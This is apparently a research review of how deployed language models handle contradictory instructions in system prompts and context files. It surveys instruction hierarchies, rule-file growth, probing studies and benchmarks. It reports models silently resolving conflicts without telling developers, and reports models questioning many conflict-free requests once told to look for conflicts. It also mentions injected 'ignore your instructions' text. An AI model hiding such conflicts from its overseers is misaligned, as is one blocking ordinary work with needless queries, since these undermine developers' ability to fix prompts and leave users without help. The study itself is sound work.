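# Detecting contradictory instructions in deployed language-model systems

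## What a contradictory instruction is and how one gets into a deployed system

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text and, increasingly, with commands to other software. Companies that build products on such a model, for example a customer-service assistant or an agent that edits code, steer it mainly with instructions written in ordinary language, which apply to every conversation. These instructions can run to hundreds of lines, and often more than one person has written them. Sometimes no reply can obey all of them. The model usually replies anyway, and the reply usually reads well, so the people who wrote the instructions don't learn about the conflict. Detecting contradictory instructions means finding such combinations without waiting for a visible mistake.

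### Where the instructions come from and how they rank

The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user speaks. A context file serves a similar purpose for a coding agent. It is a text file in the project, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent loads when it starts work there. Tool descriptions specify which outside programs the model can call, what each one does and how to phrase the call. A line in a tool description such as "always call this before answering a question about an order" steers the model as much as any sentence in the system prompt, though people tend to think of these descriptions as documentation.

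All of this reaches the model as one long input. Model developers train their models to resolve conflicts between sources using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by who sent them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks fixed "root" rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Only OpenAI can send system messages in this sense, and what is usually called a system prompt, written by the application's developer, is a "developer message". Tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some, so the model should treat a web page containing the words "ignore your instructions" as data. Each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it. Tool descriptions arrive inside a system or developer message,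 so they normally have the same rank as the standing instructions around them.

The ranking works well for the case it was built for. If the developer wants a discount code kept secret and a user asks for it, the developer's instruction wins. The ranking helps much less when both instructions come from the developer. OpenAI adds that a later message supersedes an earlier one of the same rank. This rule works when a user changes their mind, but it can't settle a conflict between two sentences in one system prompt, because both belong to the same message.

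In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize existing hierarchies for treating all instructions in one type of message as equals. They instead tag each instruction with a privilege number and have the model follow the lower number when instructions conflict. If the numbers are the same, the model should follow the instruction that appears later in the prompt. They assume that the surrounding software can assign the numbers according to each instruction's source, but two lines in one file may well have the same source and therefore the same number. Even with the tags, the best models they tested passed fewer than half of the tasks, which had up to twelve privilege levels and required obeying every instruction that took precedence.

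Context files also lack a rule for resolving contradictions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, gathers the CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it and joins them end to end. More local files come later but do not override the others. Anthropic warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" if two instructions contradict each other.

### A definition

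Zhang and colleagues define an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences the model's behaviour, so that a request to translate a text and keep it short contains two. In any given situation *s*, an instruction *i* allows some set of replies, which we can write *A*ᵢ(*s*). "Reply" here covers anything the model does in response, including a call to a tool or a refusal. Where an instruction has no bearing on the situation, it allows every reply. A set of instructions then conflicts if there is at least one reachable situation in which no reply belongs to all the sets:

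*A*₁(*s*) ∩ *A*₂(*s*) ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ(*s*) = ∅ for some reachable *s*.

The word "reachable" makes the definition depend on the deployment as well as the text. A combination of instructions that could go wrong only for customers in Brazil is harmless in a shop that does not sell there. If the shop starts selling to Brazil, the combination becomes a conflict even though nobody has changed the prompt.

The definition also refers to a set of instructions rather than a pair, because three instructions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose an assistant must always offer an unhappy customer either a refund or store credit, must never offer a refund on sale goods, and must never offer store credit to someone without an account. The assistant can always follow any two of these instructions, but it cannot follow all three when a customer without an account complains about sale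 goods. A check that compares instructions two at a time would miss this conflict.

### A refund assistant

A hypothetical assistant handles returns for an online shop. Its system prompt contains two rules, some distance apart. The language rule is "Reply only in the customer's language", and the notice rule is "When a refund is due, give the refund notice in English, word for word". They conflict when a refund is due and the customer's language is not English.

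| | Customer writes in English | Customer writes in another language |
|---|---|---|
| No refund due | Reply in English | Reply in that language |
| Refund due | Reply in English and include the notice | No reply obeys both rules |

In the bottom right corner, where the customer writes in Spanish, the language rule requires a reply entirely in Spanish, but the notice rule requires the reply to contain a particular English text, so no reply can satisfy both. Everywhere else, many replies satisfy both rules, and a tester who writes only in English will never see the conflict.

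Only a few words cause the conflict. The assistant could write in Spanish and append the English notice if the prompt didn't say "only", or translate the notice if the prompt didn't say "in English, word for word". Both lines are sensible policy, and somebody skimming the prompt would probably read them that way.

In a conditional conflict, the instructions look compatible until a particular situation arises. In a direct contradiction, such as "always use bullet points" and "never use bullet points", the instructions exclude each other whenever they apply. Context files can produce conditional conflicts just because of when they load. Claude Code reads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only once the agent opens or edits another file there, so a line in that file can contradict the project's main file in some sessions and be absent from others.

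Three other defects are similar to these. Priority is unclear when a prompt makes competing demands with equal emphasis and does not rank them, as in "IMPORTANT: keep replies under fifty words" and "CRITICAL: list every condition that applies to the refund". These instructions conflict when the conditions don't fit in fifty words, and the capital letters don't show which instruction takes priority. A hidden dependency arises when one instruction relies on something that another removes. For example, one passage may require the assistant to look up an order before promising a refund, while a privacy passage forbids it to open order records in a group chat. The assistant then cannot promise a refund in a group chat, though neither passage mentions the other. Repetition is not a conflict, since two copies of a rule allow the same replies, but someone may later edit one copy and forget the other.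 *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) checks real prompts with five rules similar to this list.

### When a specific rule is an exception

Many instructions appear to conflict but cause no trouble, because any sensible reader treats one as an exception to the other. Suppose the notice rule had said, "If the customer writes in another language, still give the refund notice in English." This version applies only where the language rule would forbid what it requires, so it would never have any effect if the language rule always prevailed. People do not normally write instructions meant to have no effect, so the reader infers that the language rule gives way in this case. Some replies then satisfy both rules, and no conflict remains. Lawyers read statutes in a similar way under the principle of *lex specialis*, by which the specific law prevails over the general one.

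The original pair does not pass that test so easily. Even if the language rule always prevailed, the notice rule would still fix the exact wording for customers who write in English. The shop's lawyers may want every customer to see the English text, or whoever wrote the line may have been picturing English-speaking customers and simply wanted nobody to paraphrase it. Some readers will still feel that the notice rule should win because it is the more specific of the two. That is a reasonable guess about what the developer meant, but the developer could remove the need to guess by adding "except for the refund notice, which stays in English".

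Wording also affects whether a narrow rule reads as an exception to a broad one. "Normally" or "unless told otherwise" in the broad rule suggests that exceptions are allowed, while "only" or "under no circumstances" suggests that they are not. Claude Code lets developers formally specify when a narrow rule applies by attaching it to a pattern of file names, so that the agent loads it only when working on matching files. The broad rule stays in the model's input, though, and the model still has to infer that the narrow rule overrides it.

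### Recognising, resolving and disclosing

Recognition, resolution and disclosure of a conflict are easy to confuse. Recognition is a model's ability to tell that instructions conflict, for instance when someone asks. Resolution is what the model does about the conflict in its reply. Disclosure is telling the user or the developer that the conflict exists.

When the refund assistant writes to its Spanish-speaking customer, it might translate the notice, which breaks the notice rule. It might instead paste the English notice into a Spanish reply or supply both versions, either of which breaks the language rule. Each of these is a resolution, and a silent one if the assistant does not mention the problem. The customer has never seen the prompt, so they cannot tell that the reply breaks a rule. The developer reading the log sees a polite message about a refund, with no mention of the conflict.

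A model can recognise conflicting instructions in one setting and resolve them without saying so in another. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions while working. It also describes a command that has Claude search the same instruction files for contradictions and propose edits, but this search is a separate task that somebody has to think of starting.

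A model can sometimes reasonably follow one of two contradictory instructions without mentioning the conflict. OpenAI wants its models typically to ignore an instruction that a higher-ranking one overrides, and few developers would want an announcement each time a user tried to talk the assistant out of its rules. But when both instructions come from the same developer, saying nothing hides the conflict from the one person who could correct the text.

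Software engineers also distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the text of a program, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that results when the program runs into the defect. The refund prompt contains a fault as soon as the shop both uses it and accepts customers who write in other languages, but no failure can occur until one of those customers is owed money. Until someone observes a failure, the fault is a latent defect.

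### How instructions pile up

People rarely write two incompatible rules at the same time. The shop's language rule might date from its launch, and the notice rule from a dispute with a customer a year later. Whoever added the second rule was trying to solve a specific problem and had no particular reason to reread the rest.

Context files are the best place to watch this happen, because many of them sit in public code repositories with a complete history of edits. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories. The median file ran from about 335 words for OpenAI's Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot, and developers had edited between 59% and 67% of the files more than once, depending on the tool. The edits mostly went in one direction. In files for Claude Code the median edit added 57 words, whereas the median deletion stayed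 below 15 words for every tool. The researchers also read 100 later edits by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions and 32 revised existing ones, while labels for deleted instructions appeared only 19 times. (One edit could carry several labels.)

It is less certain why developers add so much. The common explanation, that they add a prohibition each time the model does something wrong, fits what developers report but only a small share of the rule changes in one study. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who write rule files for AI-based code editors. Of these, 77 gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing rules, and 48 said they built up their files by adding a rule only when the AI made a mistake. The study also classified 504 actual rule changes from public projects and could attribute only 32 of them, about 6%, to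 correction. More than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied background knowledge.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since people remember a frustrating error better than routine upkeep. Edit histories may also record motives badly. The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and nearly three days for Copilot, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues take as evidence against trial-and-error repair of prompts that don't work. These gaps do count against rapid retries within one sitting, but they are weak evidence about the slower habit, which Anthropic recommends, of adding a line once Claude has made the same mistake twice.

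There is good evidence that files grow by addition, but only weak evidence that errors drive most of that growth. For contradictions, the growth by addition probably matters more than its cause. Cai and colleagues found that even when developers were correcting an error, they added a new rule in 22 of the 32 cases and edited an existing one in only 7. The 83 projects in the study held 7,310 rules, or about 88 each, and 88 rules form some 3,800 pairs. A developer who adds one more rule would have to compare it with all 88 to be sure it doesn't contradict any of them, and this would still miss contradictions that appear only when three rules are combined.

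More than nine in ten of those projects had at most three contributors. Larger teams may well do worse. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a guide to configuring the agent, describes shared repositories in which every team appends its own instructions and "nothing gets deleted", though this is a vendor's observation without counts.

Cai and colleagues warn that maintaining rule files by adding to them can make them contradictory over time, but they did not count contradictions. The nearest measurement is of conflicts between rules and code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 rules in context files about which parts of a program may import which others. The existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent working on such a project reads a rule in the context file and then sees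 code that breaks it.

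## The argument that a model which settles a conflict will not notice it

A language-model agent given contradictory instructions usually carries on working. In March 2026 Mason argued that whatever heuristic lets it do so also prevents it from recognising the instructions as contradictory: "the agent that resolves the conflict cannot be the agent that detects it". He calls this the observer's paradox, a name linguists use for an unrelated problem.

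### How the argument runs

The argument starts with how a language model handles a contradiction. The model settles it using what Mason calls "judgment", whereas a compiler will typically reject a program that declares the same variable as both a number and a piece of text. Mason's example is Claude Code, whose system prompt told it in one place always to use TodoWrite, a to-do list tool, and in another never to use it. He writes that the agent picks one of the two instructions.

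Picking one instruction usually works, since the agent can finish the job with or without a to-do list, so people don't notice the contradiction and it stays in the prompt. The argument's final step is that the judgment that gets the model past the contradiction also stops the model from noticing it. Mason concludes that detection needs "a different vantage point". In practice, developers should have something other than the running agent check its prompt, much as they already run linters, programs that scan source code for likely mistakes.

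Only the final step supports the word "cannot". The earlier steps could be true of a model that registers every conflict and never mentions one. They show that a shop shouldn't wait for its refund assistant to report a problem with the prompt, but they don't establish what the assistant can recognise. Mason offers no separate evidence for the final step. He analyses the text of prompts and runs no experiment on the thesis. He recorded 49 live sessions of Claude Code, but used them to check whether the structure of the system prompt varied between sessions. He also lists as a limitation that a contradiction in a prompt may never lead to incorrect behaviour.

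The TodoWrite example is also ambiguous. The ban is part of the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) and for proposing those changes to others. An agent that skipped the to-do list while committing might have correctly read the ban as an exception to the general rule. The word "always" in the general rule counts against that reading, so Mason's label of "direct contradiction" is defensible, but the example can't show that the agent overlooked anything.

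In people, settling a contradiction often begins with noticing it. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), drawing on earlier psychological research, describes how people who meet conflicting information tend to look for an explanation that would reconcile it. Someone who believes a shop closes on Mondays and then sees customers inside on a Monday might guess that it opens specially before Christmas. They would not look for that explanation if they hadn't noticed the mismatch. Mason's final step is probably wrong if a model's judgment works in a similar way, because resolving the conflict would depend on recognising it, but he may be right if the model follows some cruder habit. He does not identify the heuristic, so his argument can't settle which of these is true.

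### Three claims in one

"Cannot detect" could mean three things. On the inability claim, the model can't recognise a conflict between instructions in any setting. On the lapse claim, it can recognise the conflict when asked but doesn't do so during a task. On the silence claim, it recognises the conflict during the task but doesn't mention it in the reply. Mason's statement that the heuristic prevents recognition fits the inability or lapse claim, but the "invisible inconsistency" he describes would look the same under all three.

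| Claim | Asked directly about the instructions | Doing the task | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Does no better than guessing | Reply does not mention the conflict | Nothing distinguishes conflicting from compatible instructions |
| Lapse | Identifies the conflict | Reply does not mention the conflict | A difference appears when someone asks, but not during the task |
| Silence | Identifies the conflict | Reply does not mention the conflict | A difference appears during the task as well |

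All three claims predict the same reply, so reading a deployed assistant's logs won't reveal which is correct. Asking a model directly whether its instructions conflict does test whether it is unable to notice conflicts, provided the questioner also asks about compatible instructions. Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes, these conflict" would get a perfect score.

The claim that models are generally unable to notice conflicts they settle already looks doubtful. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found that models acknowledged a conflict far more often when asked about it than when doing a task. *ConInstruct* (2025) needed a category for replies that identify a conflict and then settle it, which Mason's thesis, taken literally, rules out. Mason's own method also relies on models being able to find contradictions. He first gave Claude Code's prompt to Claude Opus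 4.6, which belongs to the family of models that Claude Code runs on. It returned 21 findings, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the things it tended to notice. He didn't record which findings were correct, so they don't measure how good the model is at finding contradictions.

Telling a lapse from silence is harder. One source of evidence is the reasoning trace, the working notes that many recent models write before they reply. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a judge that already has the location of the conflict. The judge reads the trace and decides whether it identifies both instructions and shows recognition that the model can't fully satisfy both. Failures are then sorted into identification (the trace doesn't meet that test), resolution (the trace meets it but gives priority to the wrong instruction) and realization (the trace gets the priority right but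 the reply doesn't comply). An identification failure resembles a lapse. However, the scheme records no failure when the reply complies, so it leaves out a model that obeyed the right instruction without noticing the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggests that reasoning models do register contradictions as they work. It says that GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens (the word fragments that make up its trace) looking for a way to reconcile contradictory instructions "rather than picking one instruction at random". In the guide's example, a clinic's booking assistant must never schedule an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but must also assign a same-day slot without contacting the patient. If the description is accurate, it is evidence against a lapse, at least for this model, and against Mason's picture of an agent that just picks one instruction. However, the description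 comes from a vendor, and the guide gives no measurements for it. OpenAI's advice on the later GPT-5.5 warns that more reasoning can lead to overthinking and worse output when a task has conflicting instructions. A developer who monitors costs might notice the extra reasoning, but could not tell from it which lines of the prompt conflict.

### What internal activity can show

A reasoning trace may leave out things that affect the reply, so some researchers look at the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict some property from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the numbers contain information about that property.

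Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In one kind of prompt, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Using the model's internal activity just before the reply began, the probe predicted which instruction the model would follow, if either, with a score above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used the same model and 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. Their best probe predicted the winning side with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the instructions in the prompt, their phrasing and which side gave each one reached 80%, so using the internal activity improved the predictions considerably.

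These results show that the outcome is largely predictable before the model writes its first word, but they don't show that the model recognizes the conflict. Every prompt in these tests contained a conflict, so the probes learned to distinguish between outcomes and never had to detect whether a conflict was present. A model could produce the same result by weighting each instruction separately and following the one with the greater weight, without comparing their content.

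Zeng also estimated how strongly the words of each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. In about 26% of the conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, which Zeng counts as the model detecting the conflict. This seems generous, since two instructions can have opposite effects on the first token without the model representing them as incompatible. The measure may also miss conflicts that the model did detect among the other 74%, because an instruction about length, for example, may have little effect on how a reply begins.

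Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the one needed to test the lapse and silence claims in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They built a conflicting and a consistent version of each input, and their probes told the two apart with scores above 0.85 for most types of conflict. But the conflicts were between pieces of evidence, such as documents that disagree about a fact, so the result may not carry over to instructions. The obvious next step would be to repeat the comparison with contradictory system prompts while the model does an ordinary task.

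Even a positive result there would leave some doubt, because a probe may detect information that has little influence on the model's output. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this by adding directions found by their probes to the model's internal activity as it generated text. On a subset of four conflicts, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. So a detectable difference between conflicting and compatible instructions would be evidence against a lapse, but it would not prove that the difference affects the model's output.

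### Possible causes

One candidate cause is training that rewards finished answers. Developers tune models partly on ratings of their replies, and a rater may well prefer a completed refund notice to a reply that stops to point out a flaw in the shop's instructions. If this happens often, training will make the second kind of reply rarer, whatever the model registers internally, and the result will be silence. Training could also encourage a lapse, since it would not reinforce comparing the instructions if the comparison never improved the rating. All of this is conjecture. Mason doesn't test it, and the probing studies used models that had already been tuned this way. Comparing one model before and after this tuning would be a reasonable test.

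Another is that the model has no channel for reporting a faulty instruction, which is true of many deployments. The refund assistant can write only to the customer, who can't edit the prompt, and an agent whose output must fit a fixed form may have no field for comments. Developers also discourage agents from stopping to ask. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide tells the agent never to hand a task back to the user because of uncertainty, but to proceed on the most reasonable assumption. The makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, adjusted their prompt to reduce GPT-5's occasional requests for clarification because they hindered longer tasks. OpenAI's sample does ask the agent to document its assumptions afterwards, which allows some disclosure, though only to the user.

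Agents may stay silent about conflicts they recognise because they have no way to report them, but this is again conjecture. A developer could give the agent a tool for reporting contradictory instructions and count the reports. If reports appeared, the agent might have been recognising conflicts all along. But the tool's description would also prompt it to look for them, so it might be reporting conflicts it would previously have missed.

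The model might also choose by position, following whichever instruction comes first (or last) without comparing them. This case would best support Mason's final step, because the model would never make the comparison that would reveal a contradiction. There is some evidence that models choose by position, but most of it comes from tasks other than instruction-following. Yang and colleagues found that all seven models they tested favoured the earliest piece of evidence. When documents described different things that shared a name (about three documents per input on average), the first accounted for 69% of the measured influence on a summary by Llama-3.1-8B. But that model's internal activity also distinguished conflicting inputs from consistent ones, so a preference for the first item doesn't show that the model failed to register the conflict. Lee and colleagues found that order had only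 a small effect with contradictory personas, which are closer to instructions. It remains conjecture that the model makes no comparison at all.

### What counts as outside

Mason's advice to check from outside could mean giving the prompt to a different model, giving it to the same model as a separate reading task, or checking it with a rule-based program. How well his premises support each option depends on which of the three claims is true.

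If the model is unable to notice the conflict, that is a reason to check with a program. A different model might do no better than the one in use, and Mason himself warns that leading models may share blind spots from similar training data. But someone has to specify what the program looks for. Matching "always" with "never" would catch the TodoWrite lines but miss the conflict between the refund assistant's language rule and notice rule, which share little wording.

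If a model misses a contradiction because of a lapse, the same model should detect it well enough when its task is to read the prompt. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports an analogous result. Models that continued from a stored reasoning trace repeated its outdated conclusion, even when they also had the correct evidence. When they received the trace in a separate call, their answers followed the evidence. An instruction to verify the trace did not correct most of the conflicts. These conflicts were between evidence and earlier reasoning, so the results provide little direct evidence about system prompts, but they are a reason to check the prompt in a separate session rather than add "check these instructions for contradictions" to the prompt itself.

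If the agent notices the conflict but stays silent, an outside check may not be necessary, because the agent could report the conflict itself if it had permission and somewhere to send the report. A separate check would still be useful because it can find the fault before a customer runs into it. Mason's practical advice is better supported than his thesis, because under all three claims the agent, as currently set up, doesn't report the conflict to the developer.

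The running agent does have one advantage over an outside reader, who has to think of the situations in which rules conflict when checking the prompt beforehand. When a Spanish-speaking customer is owed a refund, the agent's input contains both rules and the situation that makes them conflict. Mason acknowledges a related limit of his method, which is that he examined only fixed copies of the prompts. Deployed systems often shorten or summarise a long context as they run, and this can change which instructions reach the model.

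## Experiments on whether models recognise a conflict and whether they say so

To separate recognition from disclosure, a researcher can give a model the same contradictory instructions twice, once asking whether they conflict and once as an ordinary task. *ConInstruct* (November 2025) did this with the kind of request people type into a chatbot. Its results are strong evidence that models can recognise at least some conflicts, but they also show that most models rarely mention a conflict unprompted.

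### Asking for a yes or no

The researchers wrote 100 short requests by hand, such as for an email or a plan. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, which brought the average request to 139 words. It also wrote new requirements that contradicted the existing ones. Two people corrected its work, and a third removed whatever still looked unreasonable. The researchers wanted conflicts that nobody could dispute, so a pair like "150–200 words" and "must be brief" needed rewriting. They made 864 versions, each with a single conflict, by adding one contradictory requirement to the end of a request.

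In the detection task, a model read one request, explained whether any of its requirements were impossible to satisfy together, and then answered YES or NO. The researchers grouped the conflicting versions into nine sets by type of conflict and added the 100 original, conflict-free requests to each set. They scored the models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the model reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

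F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers YES has 100% recall. On a set where half the requests conflict, its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. Two of the nine sets contain fewer conflicting requests than conflict-free ones, which lowers its average F1 to about 66%. An F1 in the sixties is therefore very weak evidence that a model can recognise a conflict.

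The researchers published only F1 scores for these nine sets. All nine contain the same 100 conflict-free requests, so a model's nine scores together are enough to calculate how many of those requests it flagged by mistake and how many real conflicts it found. The last two columns below come from that calculation.

| Model | Average F1 | Real conflicts found | Conflict-free requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
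| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 92% | 8 of 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 99% | 26 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 85% | 13 of 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.1% | 99% | 91 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 81% | 62 of 100 |
| Always answering YES | 65.6% | 100% | 100 of 100 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both found nearly every conflict, but Gemini also flagged 91 of the 100 conflict-free requests, so its YES answers were weak evidence of a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first because it rarely raised a false alarm, although it missed more conflicts than Claude. Some of Claude's 26 false alarms might be real conflicts that the annotators overlooked, since each request contained six kinds of requirement. Several of the smallest models did worse than random guessing.

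Most of the stronger models had more trouble when the two requirements were of different kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 93.1% when two phrase requirements conflicted, but only 60.3% when a keyword rule conflicted with a required phrase. One such pair bans the word "unforgettable" but requires an opening sentence that contains it. The refund assistant's conflict is similar, because one rule concerns the language of the whole reply and the other sets the wording of one part. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 88.5% on the keyword and phrase set, so this weakness may be diminishing.

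These conflicts are easier than many in a deployed prompt. The researchers avoided ambiguous and overly complex conflicts, and they list those that require several steps of reasoning as future work. Every conflict also applies as soon as the model receives the request, whereas a conditional conflict would require the model to consider a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

### What the same models do with the task

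The researchers then gave six of the models 600 requests each, with no question attached. Each request contained one to six conflicts. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies by whether the model acknowledged a conflict and what it did next, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

Being good at recognising conflicts when asked evidently doesn't make a model likely to disclose them. GPT-4o found about 85% of single conflicts when asked, but when a request contained one or two conflicts, it answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the best detection score but usually didn't mention the conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet disclosed conflicts most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it pointed out the conflict, chose a way round it and completed the task.

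The Claude models acknowledged problems more often when requests contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. This pattern is unhelpful for maintaining a prompt, because a developer would most want to hear about a single new contradiction in an otherwise sound set of rules.

The measured share of replies that don't acknowledge a conflict depends somewhat on the judge. On the sample of 400, GPT-4o classified 72% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies as not acknowledging a conflict, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 54% that way. Human labels agreed more often with GPT-4o. Both judges found that GPT-4o's own replies rarely acknowledged a conflict (4% by GPT-4o's count, 14% by Gemini's).

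Other experiments found even less disclosure. *VCIFBench* (2026) gave models instructions about videos that no reply could satisfy, and only 60 of 1,000 replies pointed this out. For 65 of the 100 items, no model mentioned a problem. In 30 items, the conflict involved three requirements, any two of which were compatible. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of which of the conflicting instructions agents follow, found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one side flagged the conflict or hedged.

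*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose stored memory of a user's preferences conflicted with a skill, which is a set of instructions for a particular job. Across 1,383 runs, the agent named the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. In 887 of these runs the agent acted by calling a tool, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it wrote no accompanying text. This silence matters to a user who wanted to know about the conflict. But these agents may write nothing when they call a tool, whether or not there is a conflict, so the result can't show that they recognised the conflict and withheld it.

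One model in that study sometimes disclosed the conflict. An instruction on how to resolve conflicts made it more compliant but less likely to disclose them. In a typical disclosure, the agent produced the structured output that the skill demanded, then briefly noted that the user preferred plain language and added a one-line version. Such a reply obeys the skill and still gives the user enough information to object.

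### Telling the model to look for conflicts

A developer could try to get a model to report conflicts by adding an instruction to look for them. *ConInstruct* tested this on 100 requests with one conflict and on the 100 conflict-free ones, putting a guiding prompt before each request. The prompt told the model to check the requirements for conflicts, to carry out the request if it found none, and otherwise to stop, point out the conflict and ask for clarification.

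| Model | Asks for clarification when there is a conflict, before → after | Questions a conflict-free request, after | Flags a conflict-free request in the yes/no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% → 96% | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 96% | 53% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% → 82% | 28% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% → 84% | 22% | 14% |

The guiding prompt worked, but at a considerable cost. Before the researchers added it, none of the four models questioned a conflict-free request. With it, GPT-4o questioned 40% of them. Its F1 of 81.4% makes this look better than it would be in use, because half the requests in the test contained a conflict. If a share *p* of requests conflict, and the model flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are real is

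precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that 5% of requests contain conflicting instructions. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 would contain a conflict, and GPT-4o would flag 48 of them. It would also flag 380 of the 950 conflict-free requests, so only 48 of its 428 flags, or about 11%, would be correct. The figure would be about 17% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the fewest false alarms. For half of GPT-4o's flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about 5% of conflict-free requests.

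The 5% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on where the check takes place. If the refund assistant's system prompt told it to look for conflicts, it would look in every conversation, though its two rules conflict only when a refund is due to someone who doesn't write in English. Most customers it interrupted would have no conflict to resolve, and none could edit the prompt. A developer who checks the whole prompt once is in a better position, because a long prompt may well be more likely than a single conversation to contain a conflict, and a false alarm takes up some of the developer's reading time instead of leaving a customer without an answer.

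In the last two columns of the table, each model raised fewer false alarms when it only had to judge the request. At the same 5%, about a quarter of GPT-4o's alarms in the yes/no task would be real, more than twice the share under the guiding prompt, although it would miss more of the conflicts. This partly supports making the check a separate task, but the yes/no prompt also asked for an explanation before the answer, and writing one may have prevented some mistakes.

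### Two personas in one system prompt

The conflicts in *ConInstruct* were in the user's own message, so the person reading a model's objection could fix the problem. Lee and colleagues instead put the conflict in the system prompt, which assigned the model two opposing personas of equal standing and gave no rule for choosing between them. One of their eight pairs combined an analyst who includes every number, even if the answer becomes hard to follow, with an explainer who leaves numbers out so that anyone can follow. Other pairs combined a buyer with a seller, or a risk-taker with someone who avoids risks.

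Each pair of personas came with 20 tasks, 10 favouring each persona, and one direct question about whether both personas could be satisfied together. Five small to mid-size models answered several wordings of these prompts, three times each. They acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of answers to the direct question, but stated it in only 22% of replies to the tasks. Another 36% of the task replies mentioned some tension without calling the personas incompatible, and the remaining 42% acknowledged no tension.

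The 50-point gap is partly due to a difference in scoring. Another language model labelled the answers. For the direct question, it was told to count any answer that described the personas as incompatible or merely "in tension" as recognising the conflict. A task reply counted towards the 22% only if it stated that the two sides conflict or can't both be satisfied. Counting any mention of tension in both cases gives 72% against 58%, a gap of 14 points. That comparison may overstate disclosure in the task replies, since a passing remark that price trades off against quality could count as noting a tension. The real gap in disclosure probably lies between the two figures, and the researchers warn that the labels depend on which model assigns them.

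Instead of refusing or asking, models took one persona's side in 45% of cases, blended the two in 30% and answered from each side in turn in 23%. Blending can hide a preference, since about 35% of the blended replies still leaned towards one persona. For the buyer and seller, the figure was roughly 70%, mostly towards the buyer. A simple count supports the finding for the analyst and the explainer, as replies under both personas often contained far fewer numbers than replies from the analyst alone, even when the judge had labelled them as a compromise.

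This mix depended much more on how the prompt described the personas than on small changes in wording. When the prompt named two separate personas, models more often answered from each side in turn, which at least shows the reader that there are two sides. When it listed the traits of both without naming either, models more often picked one. Ordinary system prompts are probably closer to the second version, because people who add a rule seldom label it as conflicting with an earlier one.

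### Whether the question suggests the answer

A direct question about compatibility hints that there may be a conflict and shows the model where to look, so a model might call two personas incompatible only because the question raised the possibility. Lee and colleagues report no direct questions about compatible personas, so their 72% has no baseline. Their wording does guard against a bias towards answering yes, because they ask whether the personas can be satisfied together, and a yes would deny the conflict.

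The conflict-free requests in *ConInstruct* help test whether models report conflicts only because the question suggests one. DeepSeek-R1 answered YES to 92% of the conflicting requests and 8% of the others. The question was the same for both groups, so it can't account for the difference. GPT-4o mini, which Lee and colleagues also tested, flagged about 93% of the conflicting requests and 28% of the conflict-free ones. These models can tell many conflicting instructions from compatible ones.

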